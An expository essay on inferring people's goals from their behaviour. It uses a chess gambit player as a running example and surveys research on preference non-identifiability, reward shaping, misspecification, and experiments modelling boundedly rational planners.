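People who often play against someone may judge a copy's likeness better than the player can, because they have faced that person's style. A regular opponent could try to pick out the player's ghost from several unlabelled ones, even when the player can no longer take part. GamesRadar+ reports that one Tekken 8 player preserved the ghost of a brother who died shortly after the game came out.

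Chess websites have bots named after famous players. A bot with a grandmaster's name might convince many opponents even if it had little more than a suitable rating and a list of the grandmaster's favourite openings. Because the grandmasters' real games are public, outsiders could test these bots more easily than most commercial copies. They could collect a few thousand games from each bot, swap the names as Hanna did, and check whether the bot called Carlsen plays more like Carlsen than the other bots do. Leaving out the openings would show whether the resemblance lasts into the middlegame.

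## Why one pattern of behaviour fits many preferences

Suppose a bot built from the gambit player's games predicts the player's moves as well as anyone could, and nobody can tell its games from the player's own. We still wouldn't know whether the player enjoys attacking or overestimates how well it works, and a small calculation shows why.

### Three explanations of one sacrifice

In a position that keeps coming up, a certain sacrifice wins 45 per cent of the time and a safe move wins 50 per cent. The player sacrifices 73 per cent of the time. A common model of imperfect choice gives the probability of the sacrifice as

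P(sacrifice) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βD)),

where D is the value the player puts on the sacrifice minus the value they put on the safe move. The number β sets how strongly that difference affects the choice. At β = 0 the player picks at random. At a high positive β they almost always pick the move they value more, and at a negative β they tend to pick the move they value less. Researchers call someone with a positive β "Boltzmann-rational".

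Count a win as 1 and anything else as 0. A player with β = 20 who wants only to win and knows the odds has D = 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05. Then βD is −1, and this player sacrifices 27 per cent of the time. A rate of 73 per cent requires βD = 1, and there are several ways to get it:

| Explanation | β | Value of the sacrifice | Value of the safe move | βD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for attack | 20 | 0.45 + 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
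| False belief | 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Perverse choice | −20 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1 |

The first player enjoys an attack as much as ten extra percentage points of winning chances. The second wants only to win but wrongly believes that the sacrifice wins 55 per cent of the time. The third also wants only to win and knows the true odds, but tends to choose the worse move anyway. Such a person would be strange, but the formula fits them as well as it fits the other two.

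Many other combinations fit too. If t is the player's taste for attacking and e is the amount by which they overestimate the sacrifice, the rate is 73 per cent whenever

t + e = 0.05 + 1/β.

A second position can narrow this down. Suppose another sacrifice wins 40 per cent of the time, against 50 for the safe move, and the player chooses it half the time. If t and e are the same in both positions, only β = 20 fits. This rules out the perverse player, who would choose the second sacrifice 88 per cent of the time. But the two positions fix only the sum of t and e, at 0.10. Even with more positions of this kind, we couldn't tell how much of that sum is taste and how much is misjudgement.

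Habit is another possibility. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies choices between pairs of options and adds a default leaning towards one option, regardless of its value. It proves that for any set of values, and any degree of attention to them, some set of defaults fits the choices exactly. For a player who wants only to win, knows the odds and has β = 20, a default of 2 in favour of the sacrifice gives 20 × (−0.05) + 2 = 1, so the player again chooses the sacrifice 73 per cent of the time.

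A copy that sacrifices 73 per cent of the time matches the player perfectly under any of these explanations, but the help the player would want depends on which one is true. As with the coach, a player who likes attacking would want help finding sounder attacks, and one with a false belief would want to know the real odds. The perverse player might want a warning before making the move.

An assistant that has only the games can't serve all of these players. If it gives the lesson on odds with probability 0.7, it helps the misinformed player 70 per cent of the time and the attacking player at most 30 per cent. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that when two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions, any method that uses only the records is wrong at least half the time in one of them. A longer record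 of the same kind doesn't help, but interventions, reliable statements from the person or a justified restriction on the possibilities can.

### What would tell them apart

One intervention is to show the player the true odds. Another is to wait for the odds to change, perhaps because opponents have learned a better defence and the sacrifice now wins only 35 per cent of the time. Suppose that all three players notice this drop, but the misinformed one still overrates the sacrifice by ten points:

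| Explanation | As recorded | After learning the true odds | After the odds fall to 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for attack | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| False belief | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| Perverse choice | 73% | 73% | 95% |

Only the player with the false belief would play differently after learning the odds, because the other two already knew them. When the odds fall, the first two players sacrifice less and the perverse one sacrifices more, so the two tests together distinguish all three. A copy trained on the original games can't replace the player in the first test, because nobody had told the player the odds in those games.

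Both tests need assumptions about the player, however. A player who keeps attacking after seeing the odds might not believe them. One who stops might have enjoyed attacking until it became embarrassing, in which case the test changed the preference it was meant to measure. Armstrong and Mindermann worry about a commercial version, in which a system shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.

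### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this ambiguity has no limit unless we assume something about the planner. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner always produces π, whatever the reward is. So if the planner can be anything, the gambit player's games are compatible with wanting to win, to lose or to keep the bishops on dark squares.

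They also give three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward, which fit every move but explain nothing:

- The player wants nothing, so the reward is always 0, and the planner produces the player's moves regardless.
- The player wants only to make the moves they make. Each such move earns 1 and every other move earns 0, and the planner greedily takes the highest immediate reward.
- The player hates exactly the moves they make. Each costs 1, and the planner always takes the lowest reward available.

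Any sensible explanation also has an exact opposite that predicts the same behaviour. For example, the opposite of a player with β = 20 who wants to win and enjoys attacking is a player with β = −20 who wants to lose and dislikes attacking. Both β and D change sign, so βD stays the same, and the two explanations give the same probability in every position, whatever the odds are and whatever anyone tells the player. The perverse player in the tables was easier to rule out because only their β was reversed.

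This matters for an assistant that acts on what it has inferred. Regret is the value lost by not doing what would be best under the person's actual reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that if every reward function remains possible, then whatever the assistant does, its regret under some of them is at least half the worst possible regret.

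### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner cannot rule out contrived explanations, such as that the gambit player wants nothing, by preferring simple ones, as scientists often do. They use the standard measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the player's moves in every position is a million bits long. Any pair of planner and reward that fits the player also provides a program for those moves, since a computer can apply the planner to the reward. So no such pair can be much shorter than a million bits.

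The degenerate pairs come very close to this minimum. To build one, we take the program for the moves and add an instruction such as "ignore the reward" or "give 1 for whatever move this program makes". If the program takes 1,000,000 bits and the instruction takes 100, the pair takes 1,000,100 bits.

A realistic pair has to describe the player's goals and mistakes as well as reproduce the moves. If this takes 10,000 bits more than the moves alone, and the degenerate pair takes 100 more, the realistic pair is 9,900 bits longer. The usual formal preference for simplicity halves an explanation's initial probability for each extra bit, so the learner would be practically certain of the degenerate pair. Excluding the three pairs individually wouldn't solve the problem, because slight variations on them would take their place, and the reversed version of the realistic pair is only a few bits longer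 or shorter than the original.

The proof that the degenerate pairs are short assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the realistic pair is a single symbol and everything else is enormously long, but that would build the answer into the language, so the assumption seems fair. Penalising slow programs does not solve the problem. The second pair looks slow, because its planner must run the whole policy once for every legal move it considers, but the first pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similar in length would exclude all three pairs, but someone could get round this by using the first pair in half of all positions and the second in the other half.

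Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the claim that a realistic pair is longer is only a conjecture. They support it by pointing out how much detail a realistic pair must contain. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and may change their minds after hearing an argument. If such judgements depend on culture and circumstance, they are probably not a simple function of behaviour.

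But this evidence shows mainly that a realistic pair is complicated, and the gambit player's moves are complicated too. If goals, beliefs and a flawed search for good moves produce those moves, the shortest program for the moves might already contain something like the realistic pair. The degenerate pairs would then be longer than the realistic one by the 100 bits needed to construct them, and simplicity would count heavily against them. So much of the argument depends on the conjecture.

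A similar argument applies to physics, since one could describe the universe with no initial conditions and a set of "laws" that list every event, yet physicists get on well with simple theories. The difference is that a physical theory mainly has to predict every experiment correctly, while here the learner starts with all the correct predictions and the pairs differ only in which part of the process is the goal. It also isn't obvious that a brain contains a separate part that corresponds to a reward function.

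The conjecture holds only if human judgements of error are hard to compute from behaviour, and nobody has proved that they are. Realistic rival explanations may be the bigger problem in practice. A rule against absurd planners would exclude a player who wants nothing, but a taste for attack and a false belief are both ordinary explanations, and a short program could describe either.

### What stays ambiguous when the planner is known

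A player's preferences are much less ambiguous if we know the planner exactly. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some of the remaining ambiguity is only a choice of units. A perfectly rational player who values a win at 1, a draw at a half and a loss at 0 acts the same as one who values them at 100, 50 and 0. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the player's behaviour either.

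Potential shaping is a less obvious case. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give the formula as

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where action a leads from situation s to situation s′. The discount rate γ is the weight of a reward that comes one step later, and Φ assigns any number we like to each situation.

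For example, let γ be 1, and let Φ be 1 in every position that belongs to the attack and 0 everywhere else, including the end of the game. The new reward function adds 1 when the player starts the attack and subtracts 1 when the attack ends. The two always cancel, so a player with this reward makes the same choices as one who cares only about winning. Someone who looked only at the reward for the sacrifice would see a large bonus and might mistake it for a love of attacking.

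Shaping changes the values of all the actions available in a situation by the same amount. The choices stay the same because they depend only on the differences between those values, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), shaping is the only ambiguity left in a Boltzmann-rational person's reward if that reward depends on the situation and the action, and we know the discount rate and how the environment responds.

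This ambiguity is fairly harmless. Skalse and Abate note that shaping never changes which of two policies is better, so an assistant could use either version of the reward and give the same advice. But this holds only if the assistant's model of the planner is correct.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Suppose the player's discount rate is 0.98, the learner assumes 0.99, and Φ is 1,000 in attacking positions. At a rate of 0.99, the learner can't distinguish the original reward from the shaped one and may settle on either. At the player's real rate, the shaping no longer cancels, and each move that leads to an attacking position carries an extra reward of (0.99 − 0.98) × 1,000 = 10, which is ten times the value of a win. Anyone who used the shaped reward with the correct discount rate would conclude that the player wants to attack for as long as possible and hardly cares about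 winning.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. They prove that if the learner assumes the wrong discount rate, however small the error, the reward function it infers can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about how the environment responds. In chess, that includes the opponent's replies, so a small error about how often people accept the sacrifice could have the same effect.

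Tiny errors in the observed policy can matter too. Suppose two moves are otherwise equally good and the player has a faint preference for attacking, worth 0.0002. With β = 20, they attack 50.1 per cent of the time, while a player with the opposite preference attacks 49.9 per cent of the time. A slightly inaccurate copy of one player could look like the other. The scale counts this as a very large error because it ignores how strong a preference is, even though the mistake would make almost no difference to this player.

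If the learner has the complete policy, assuming the wrong positive β is harmless because it scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor, which leaves their ranking of policies unchanged. β mattered in the sacrifice example only because we fixed the value of a win at 1 and looked at a single position.

These theorems are about guarantees, so they don't show that a typical small error is disastrous. A learner could exclude rewards with values of Φ as large as 1,000. Skalse and Abate suggest restrictions like this, but warn that the allowed rewards must still include the person's true reward.

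Larger errors about the planner are easy to make in ordinary life. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew the opening hours would infer that they wanted a walk instead of a drink. In another example, someone does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 per cent of their actions correctly. A model with the right goal but some wrong details could easily score less, so choosing the model that predicts best could mean choosing the wrong goal.

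In another simulation, a learner observes Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. A learner that allows only for random slips is very confident after six days that she doesn't care about the task, while one that also allows for procrastination never becomes confident of this.

Procrastination causes trouble even when the learner models it correctly. Most methods assume exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. People seem to be closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight such as 1/(1 + t). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising costs 16 at the next step, and the benefit a step later is worth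 30. Before joining, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so it looks worthwhile. After joining, exercise is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

The person's behaviour depends on how they handle this conflict. A "resolute" person joins and exercises as planned. A "naïve" one joins and then goes home, while a "sophisticated" one foresees this and never joins. The last two don't exercise, though both would benefit from it by the standard they applied at the start.

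Skalse and Abate study slightly random versions of all three. They show that even with unlimited data and the correct model of the person, the behaviour is generally compatible with reward functions that recommend different actions to someone who discounts exponentially. So a person's behaviour alone may not be enough for an assistant to work out what they would do if they were consistent over time.

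### The "easy" goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how to find any reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. He called this the easy goal inference problem, because a real learner would also have to cope with limited data and computing power, but he judged that it was still wide open.

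The hard part is deciding which behaviour counts as a mistake. Christiano suspected that a model of the person's mistakes would be about as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour. The gambit player's table would even include what they do after seeing the true odds, but someone would still have to decide whether they were correcting a belief or their taste had changed.

One way to narrow down the possible preferences is to put the person in more informative situations. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent might also value another square, y, that lies on that path. Moving the walls so that x is far away and y is close can show whether the agent values y, and how much.

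If experimenters could arrange any situation they liked, they would need few experiments to work out an agent's preferences. They would first find the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs, halving the number of candidates each time. They would then offer a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and worst states, adjusting the odds until the agent was indifferent. Each experiment can test many states at once, so 1,000 states and an accuracy of 1 per cent would take fewer than 30 experiments.

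But the method assumes that the agent always acts optimally. If the gambit player overrated every attack by ten points, the experiments would consistently indicate a taste for attacking worth 0.10. Christiano's table also contains the result of every such experiment, so choosing situations cleverly saves time but doesn't solve the easy problem.

A related idea is to observe what the person settles on after learning from experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if someone's average loss from imperfect choices eventually disappears, an observer can recover their preferred action in each situation, but in general nothing more. This assumes that experience corrects their mistakes. To notice reliably that one move wins 45 per cent of the time and another 50, the gambit player would need to try each about 800 times, so in most positions they could hold a false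 belief for life.

Another reply is that a simple model of errors may be good enough in a narrow domain. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Travellers mostly agree about what makes a route good, and have plenty of practice at choosing one. Christiano accepted that inference could work in such cases, but doubted that it would extend to designing a city or running a company. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise expect ambiguity and wrong assumptions to disappear only in very narrow domains, if at all. Experiments on people can test whether a given error model is adequate.

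The most natural objection is that people infer one another's goals every day and usually agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that they do, and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. They argue that nobody could have learned these assumptions from observed behaviour alone. Agreement doesn't show that the assumptions are correct, since people can share the same mistakes. The assumptions also probably work best for people who resemble the observer.

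In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player called Alice holds a very strong hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She might want his money and think her hand is probably better, given the odds. Or she might want to please him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. She would call in both cases, so the call doesn't show which she wants. An observer could learn more by seeing what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she wants the same thing in both situations.

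## Experiments in inferring goals from fallible people

Only Alice knows whether she wants Bob's money, so others can't check what they infer about it. Experimenters can check their inferences if they choose the goal themselves, either by programming a character to pursue it or by giving it to a person as a task.

Two recent studies with human participants use this approach. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), people watch computer characters in a small maze with several treasure chests. The experimenters decide which chest each character wants and whether the character is an expert or a novice. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), people watch someone choose between two ways of splitting a payoff and then predict that person's next choice. The choosers are programs in one experiment and real people in another. The experimenters can compare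 an inferred preference with the true one when the chooser is a program, but for real people they can only check whether the predictions come true.

Much of the other research uses only simulated characters, for a reason that Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give in *Human irrationality*. If experimenters asked people what they valued, they would have to make assumptions about the biases they want to study in order to decide how far to trust the answers.

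### How a limited search leads to a failed plan

A Boltzmann-rational person knows what each action is worth but sometimes picks a worse one. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models mistakes as errors in planning. One of its test puzzles is a maze where a character tries to fetch one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. If a gem is behind two doors, a character that uses its only key on the first will get stuck at the second.

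The model produces this mistake in a few steps. The character draws a random search budget, which is the number of positions it will examine before it acts (about 40 on average in the main tests). It then explores possible routes, choosing which position s to examine next with probability proportional to

e^(−f(s)/γ), where f(s) = c(s) + h(s).

Here c is the cost of reaching the position, h is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the gem, and γ sets how random the search is. When the budget runs out, the character walks to the last position it picked and plans again from there.

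The estimate h ignores the doors, so a position just past the first door looks close to the gem. If the search stops there, the character uses its key and gets stuck. A longer search might have shown that the character needed more keys first.

To infer the goal, the program runs this model for each gem and compares the results with what the character did. Suppose all three gems are equally likely at the start. The model unlocks the first door in 30 per cent of its runs when the goal is the red gem, 4 per cent when it is the yellow and 2 per cent when it is the blue. If the character unlocks that door, the probability of the red gem rises to

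0.30 / (0.30 + 0.04 + 0.02) ≈ 83 per cent.

The program keeps a small set of hypotheses, ten per goal in the main tests, instead of working out every possible plan. Each hypothesis consists of a goal and a partial plan. After each action, the program gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit, and it extends a plan only when the character has reached the end of it or done something unexpected.

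Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method on simulated characters and on five people, who each provided 30 recordings. The second puzzle in this table involves stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The figures show how often the program's top choice was the true goal, three quarters of the way through a recording:

| Who produced the actions | Three gems | Five words |
|---|---|---|
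| Simulated planner that matches the model | 73% | 87% |
| Simulated planner that gives up sooner | 53% | 70% |
| Simulated planner with a different distance estimate | 90% | 43% |
| Simulated Boltzmann-rational agent | 58% | 82% |
| Five people | 79% | 73% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 20% |

With people, the program was wrong 21 per cent of the time with three candidate goals and 27 per cent with five. This is encouraging, since nobody had fitted the model to these people. But a sample of five is very small, and the third row shows how much the details can matter. The 90 per cent comes from characters with a better sense of distance than the model assumed, and the 43 per cent from characters with a cruder one.

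It is less clear that the new error model finds goals more accurately than the old one. In a separate test on simulated characters, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues helped a Boltzmann model with its calculations by giving it, in advance, the positions each character would visit. Three-quarters of the way through, this model identified the right goal slightly more often than their method did (80 per cent against 74 for gems, and 96 against 91 for words), though it assigned the true goal a lower probability. Without that help, its calculations for the gem puzzle never converged and it did no better than guessing. Much of the new method's advantage is therefore that it needs less computation.

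### Misspellings and slips

People also forget what they were doing or drop things. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds both kinds of error to the planning model. At each step, the character has a small chance of swapping its goal for a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear", and a small chance of doing something it hadn't planned. The program can then attribute an odd action to a confused goal, a short-sighted plan or a slip of the hand.

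The researchers designed 16 recordings for each puzzle and asked people to judge the goal as the action unfolded. They analysed answers from 18 people for the gem puzzle and 27 for the word puzzle. The full model's judgements correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 and 0.86 respectively, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In one recording, a character used up its keys and could no longer reach the red gem. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. A Boltzmann model's judgement shifted towards the yellow gem, because that was now the only one the character could reach without a key.

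Modeling the extra kinds of error didn't always help, and it gives a model more ways to explain an action wrongly. When the gem-seeking characters took a few accidental steps, simpler models that allowed only for slips matched people's judgments slightly better. In the word puzzle, other models also did slightly better on short-sighted plans and on slips.

The high correlations show that the model interprets mistakes much as people do, not that it finds the true goal. The participants earned points for giving the true goal a high probability, so the researchers could score their answers, but the main analysis compares the models with the participants. The researchers also chose each model's settings to maximise that agreement. People needn't be aware of how they interpret mistakes. The participants noticed that a mistake had occurred in 81 per cent of the relevant gem recordings and 70 per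 cent of the word recordings, but identified slips correctly only 20 per cent of the time.

### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) had already used people's judgements as a standard for another kind of mistake. Its simulated characters walk through a small town looking for lunch. One sets off towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. She may have given in to temptation, like the naïve gym member who joins and never exercises. Another takes a longer route to the café, perhaps to avoid passing the shop.

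The program calculates how probable the observed route would be under many combinations of preferences, beliefs, degrees of impatience and random error. It can therefore infer that someone prefers the option they choose less often. In one test, a character ate doughnuts on two days out of three, and the program calculated a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café. A version that did not model temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and could explain the day at the café only as a random error.

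When 50 human judges were asked about the same three days, 54 per cent (plus or minus seven points) also chose the café. The paper presents this as agreement with the model. The judges could just as well have been evenly split, which would still be evidence against the simple rule that people prefer whatever they choose most often.

The other two experiments were about how people explain such behaviour. The 120 people who knew that the character had accurate information, and had seen her choose the café before, rated temptation or avoiding it as the best explanation. Another 71 people saw one route each without that background and wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested that the character didn't know a shop was open or closed, or just preferred the place she went to. The program ranked the same three explanations highest for each route.

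No real person took these routes, so no one's actual preferences could settle the matter. Evans and colleagues say that finding an alternative to human judgement is a priority for later work.

### Learning the errors from examples

All these programs start with a researcher's list of possible errors. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the errors from data instead. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, which takes a maze and a set of rewards and produces a policy. If the planner can be anything, any reward fits any behaviour, so they needed a further restriction and tried two.

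One version of the method learned the planner from 7,000 mazes with known demonstrator rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The other version had no known rewards. On the assumption that the demonstrator was fairly competent, it started with a network trained to plan almost perfectly, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

All the demonstrators were simulated. Six followed consistent rules, five of them with a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and six were noisy versions of the same characters. The researchers scored each method by how much an ideal planner would earn if it relied on the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum. Averaged over each set of six, the results were:

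| How the method obtained its planner | Consistent demonstrators | Noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming perfect choices | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann-rational choices | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, starting from near-perfect planning | 87% | 86% |
| Network, with no such starting point | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation, assuming near-perfect choices | 96% | 48% |

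Learning the demonstrators' biases gave better results on average than assuming the wrong ones. But when the demonstrators were consistent, an exact calculation with a slightly wrong assumption did even better, because the neural network planned imprecisely. Even a biased demonstrator usually ended up at the best square in the maze, and knowing that square was enough to score well. The exact calculation failed badly once the demonstrators also acted at random.

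The fifth row is the most relevant to copying people. Without the near-perfect starting point, the method was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do when the researchers moved the walls, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. For the perfect demonstrator, it predicted 72 per cent of actions, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from near-perfect planning. Planning with its inferred rewards, however, earned only 3 per cent of the maximum, compared with 89 per cent for the other version. Steinhardt and Evans described this problem, in which the best predictor infers the wrong goal.

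Without the starting point, the method scored the same 2.6 per cent for all twelve demonstrators. This may be because the network learned to produce the actions without using the rewards, as in the degenerate pair where the player wants nothing.

More recently, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) came close to the maximum score on this benchmark. Its method learns from examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. It doesn't need a description of the demonstrators' errors, but new demonstrators must behave like those in the examples. Researchers can produce as many of these examples as they like for simulated characters, but for real people they would first have to know what each person wanted. This difficulty led Chan and colleagues to use simulations.

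### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

Chan and colleagues found that a fallible person's goals can often be easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's. Suppose only one move in a position wins. A perfect player who wants only to win will play it, and so will one who also slightly enjoys attacking, so the move doesn't tell them apart. If both players are short-sighted and miss the win, they may choose different moves, which can reveal which of them enjoys attacking.

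The measure was the mutual information between a person's reward function and their policy, which is higher when people who want different things behave differently.

In a simulated driving task, the driver had one of four possible preferences about speed and other features of the drive. Identifying the preference with certainty would take 1.39 units of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the preference was, so an observer learned almost nothing about it (0.004 units). A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so the observer learned 0.70 units, about enough to halve the list of candidates.

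Chan and colleagues also simulated eight types of irrationality in 20 small random environments. With enough data, seven of the eight types were, at some strength, more informative about the simulated agent's goals than perfect rationality was. The exception was a distorted view of gains and losses.

This only helps an observer who knows about the irrationality. When the program assumed that the biased characters were Boltzmann-rational, its inferences could be worse than its initial guesses. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was enough to do much better than the Boltzmann assumption. An assistant might therefore benefit from knowing that the gambit player is short-sighted, even if it doesn't know exactly how far ahead the player looks. But all this evidence comes from simulations where each character has one bias, and real people have several at once.

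### How wrong the error model can be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study what happens when the model of the person is nearly right. They first prove that when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, for any finite record and any assumed model there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. They construct such a person by making the recorded actions, and almost nothing else, more likely than the model predicts. They argue that real people are unlikely to differ from a model in this way.

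They then prove a more hopeful result,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the extra log loss from predicting the person's actions with the assumed model instead of the true one, and c measures how sharply the actions distinguish one reward from another. Better models of people then guarantee better inferences. The proof requires that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues show that an equivalent condition can fail even in a simple navigation problem.

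Hong and colleagues' encouraging theorem assumes that the behaviour fits only one reward function, so it applies only once something else has removed the ambiguity. This assumption rules out the shaping behind Skalse and Abate's examples, so the theorem is consistent with their proof that a tiny error about the discount rate can ruin an inference.

Hong and colleagues also used data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The program had to infer the pad's position, a number between 0 and 1, from a behavioural clone of all ten players' combined recordings. The researchers started with a model that assumed nearly perfect flying and gradually mixed in the clone's behaviour. As the model became more human-like, the error in the inferred position fell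 steadily, with no sign that a small remaining flaw in the model could cause a large error.

The result for a real bias is encouraging. But the same clone provided both the behaviour to be explained and the improvements to the model, so a perfect model was available from the start. The experiment also provides little evidence about individuals, because it merged the ten players into one.

### Planning limits of individual players

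If a person's mistakes come from limited planning, measuring those limits would be useful. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer how much computation someone does before choosing. For example, a character who prefers an orange star to a blue one might take the orange star when it is easy to find, but go for the blue star when finding the orange one requires a longer search, even though the orange one is no further away. Limited search explains this much better than a change of taste does.

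The same idea suggests a test for the gambit player. Some sacrifices fail to a reply two moves later, and others only to a defence eight moves deep. A player who misjudges attacks because they don't search far enough ahead should make more of the deeper mistakes. One who enjoys attacking for its own sake may make both kinds, as long as they weaken the player's position by a similar amount. The test wouldn't detect a player who sees the defence and still overrates the attack.

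Jacob and colleagues first tried their method on five simulated characters in a maze. The method recovered the characters' search budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of their actions, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model. The researchers suggest the remaining errors came from the inferred rewards. If so, the method estimated the characters' planning depth more accurately than their goals.

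They also used recordings of 948 games between people in which the goal was known. A speaker privately saw which of three colours was the target and described it to a listener. A program that took the descriptions literally identified the target 83.3 per cent of the time. One that also accounted for how much speakers of different skill reasoned about their listeners did only slightly better, at 84.0 per cent. The improvement was small because there were only three candidates and the descriptions were fairly clear.

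In chess, the researchers assumed that everyone wanted to win and fitted search budgets to groups of players. Accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 42.1 per cent with plain imitation to 43.6 per cent with a fixed amount of search, and to about 44.2 per cent with a separate budget distribution for each group. Budgets were larger for stronger players, stronger opponents and slower games. These patterns make sense, but they describe skill and circumstances more than style. Because the model includes only one goal, it can explain a gambit played for fun only as the result of poor planning or chance.

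van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, do fit individuals. They use a game like noughts and crosses on a board of four rows and nine columns, where the aim is to get four pieces in a row. Their model of a player counts useful patterns on the board, such as three in a row, and gives each pattern a weight. It then looks ahead along the most promising lines, sometimes overlooking a pattern by chance. For each of 40 people, the researchers estimated the weights, the amount of search and the rate of oversights. The model predicted 40.8 per cent of moves it hadn't seen, well above chance.

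The fitted numbers also helped predict how long people took to decide and, for ten people whose eyes the researchers tracked, where they looked. Thirty observers could tell the model's games from human ones only 55.4 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The researchers could test whether the model resembles a particular person by predicting each person's moves with other people's fitted numbers, as McIlroy-Young and colleagues did with their personal chess networks.

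These numbers seem to describe skill and error much better than taste. Thirty people who played five sessions gained about 90 rating points. The researchers attribute 36 of these to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, with a small loss from changes in the pattern weights. Two equally strong players could still differ, with one looking further ahead and the other overlooking less. That difference would count as style in the sense used here, even if both players wanted only to win.

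Such a difference would also have to be stable. When the researchers gave another 30 people more time per move, the players planned more deeply but also overlooked more, and didn't play detectably better. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* treats depth as something people adjust, and uses puzzles that require planning between one and eight targets ahead. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* contrasts an expert model, based on the four-in-a-row research, that looks about five moves ahead with a shallower model for people who are new to a game. Somebody's planning depth in a familiar game may therefore be a poor predictor of how they plan elsewhere.

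If the gambit player played this game, a taste for attacking would most likely show up in the pattern weights, perhaps as unusual weight on patterns that threaten to win. But that weight could mean either that the player overestimates those patterns or that they just like making threats. Van Opheusden and colleagues compare the players' weights with the true values of positions and call the result "heuristic quality", a measure that treats any departure from the true values as a misjudgement.

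Another of their experiments could help separate the two. In it, 40 people played the game and then rated their chances of winning in 84 positions. The weights fitted to their moves predicted these ratings moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.38, so the weights seem to reflect beliefs at least in part. If someone kept choosing threats but rated the resulting positions accurately, taste would be a more plausible explanation. The correlation is weak enough to allow for this, but flaws in the model or careless ratings could also explain the weakness. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* uses neural networks to estimate how much of people's play in this game a better model could predict, which would help show how much of the mismatch between the weights and the ratings comes from the model.

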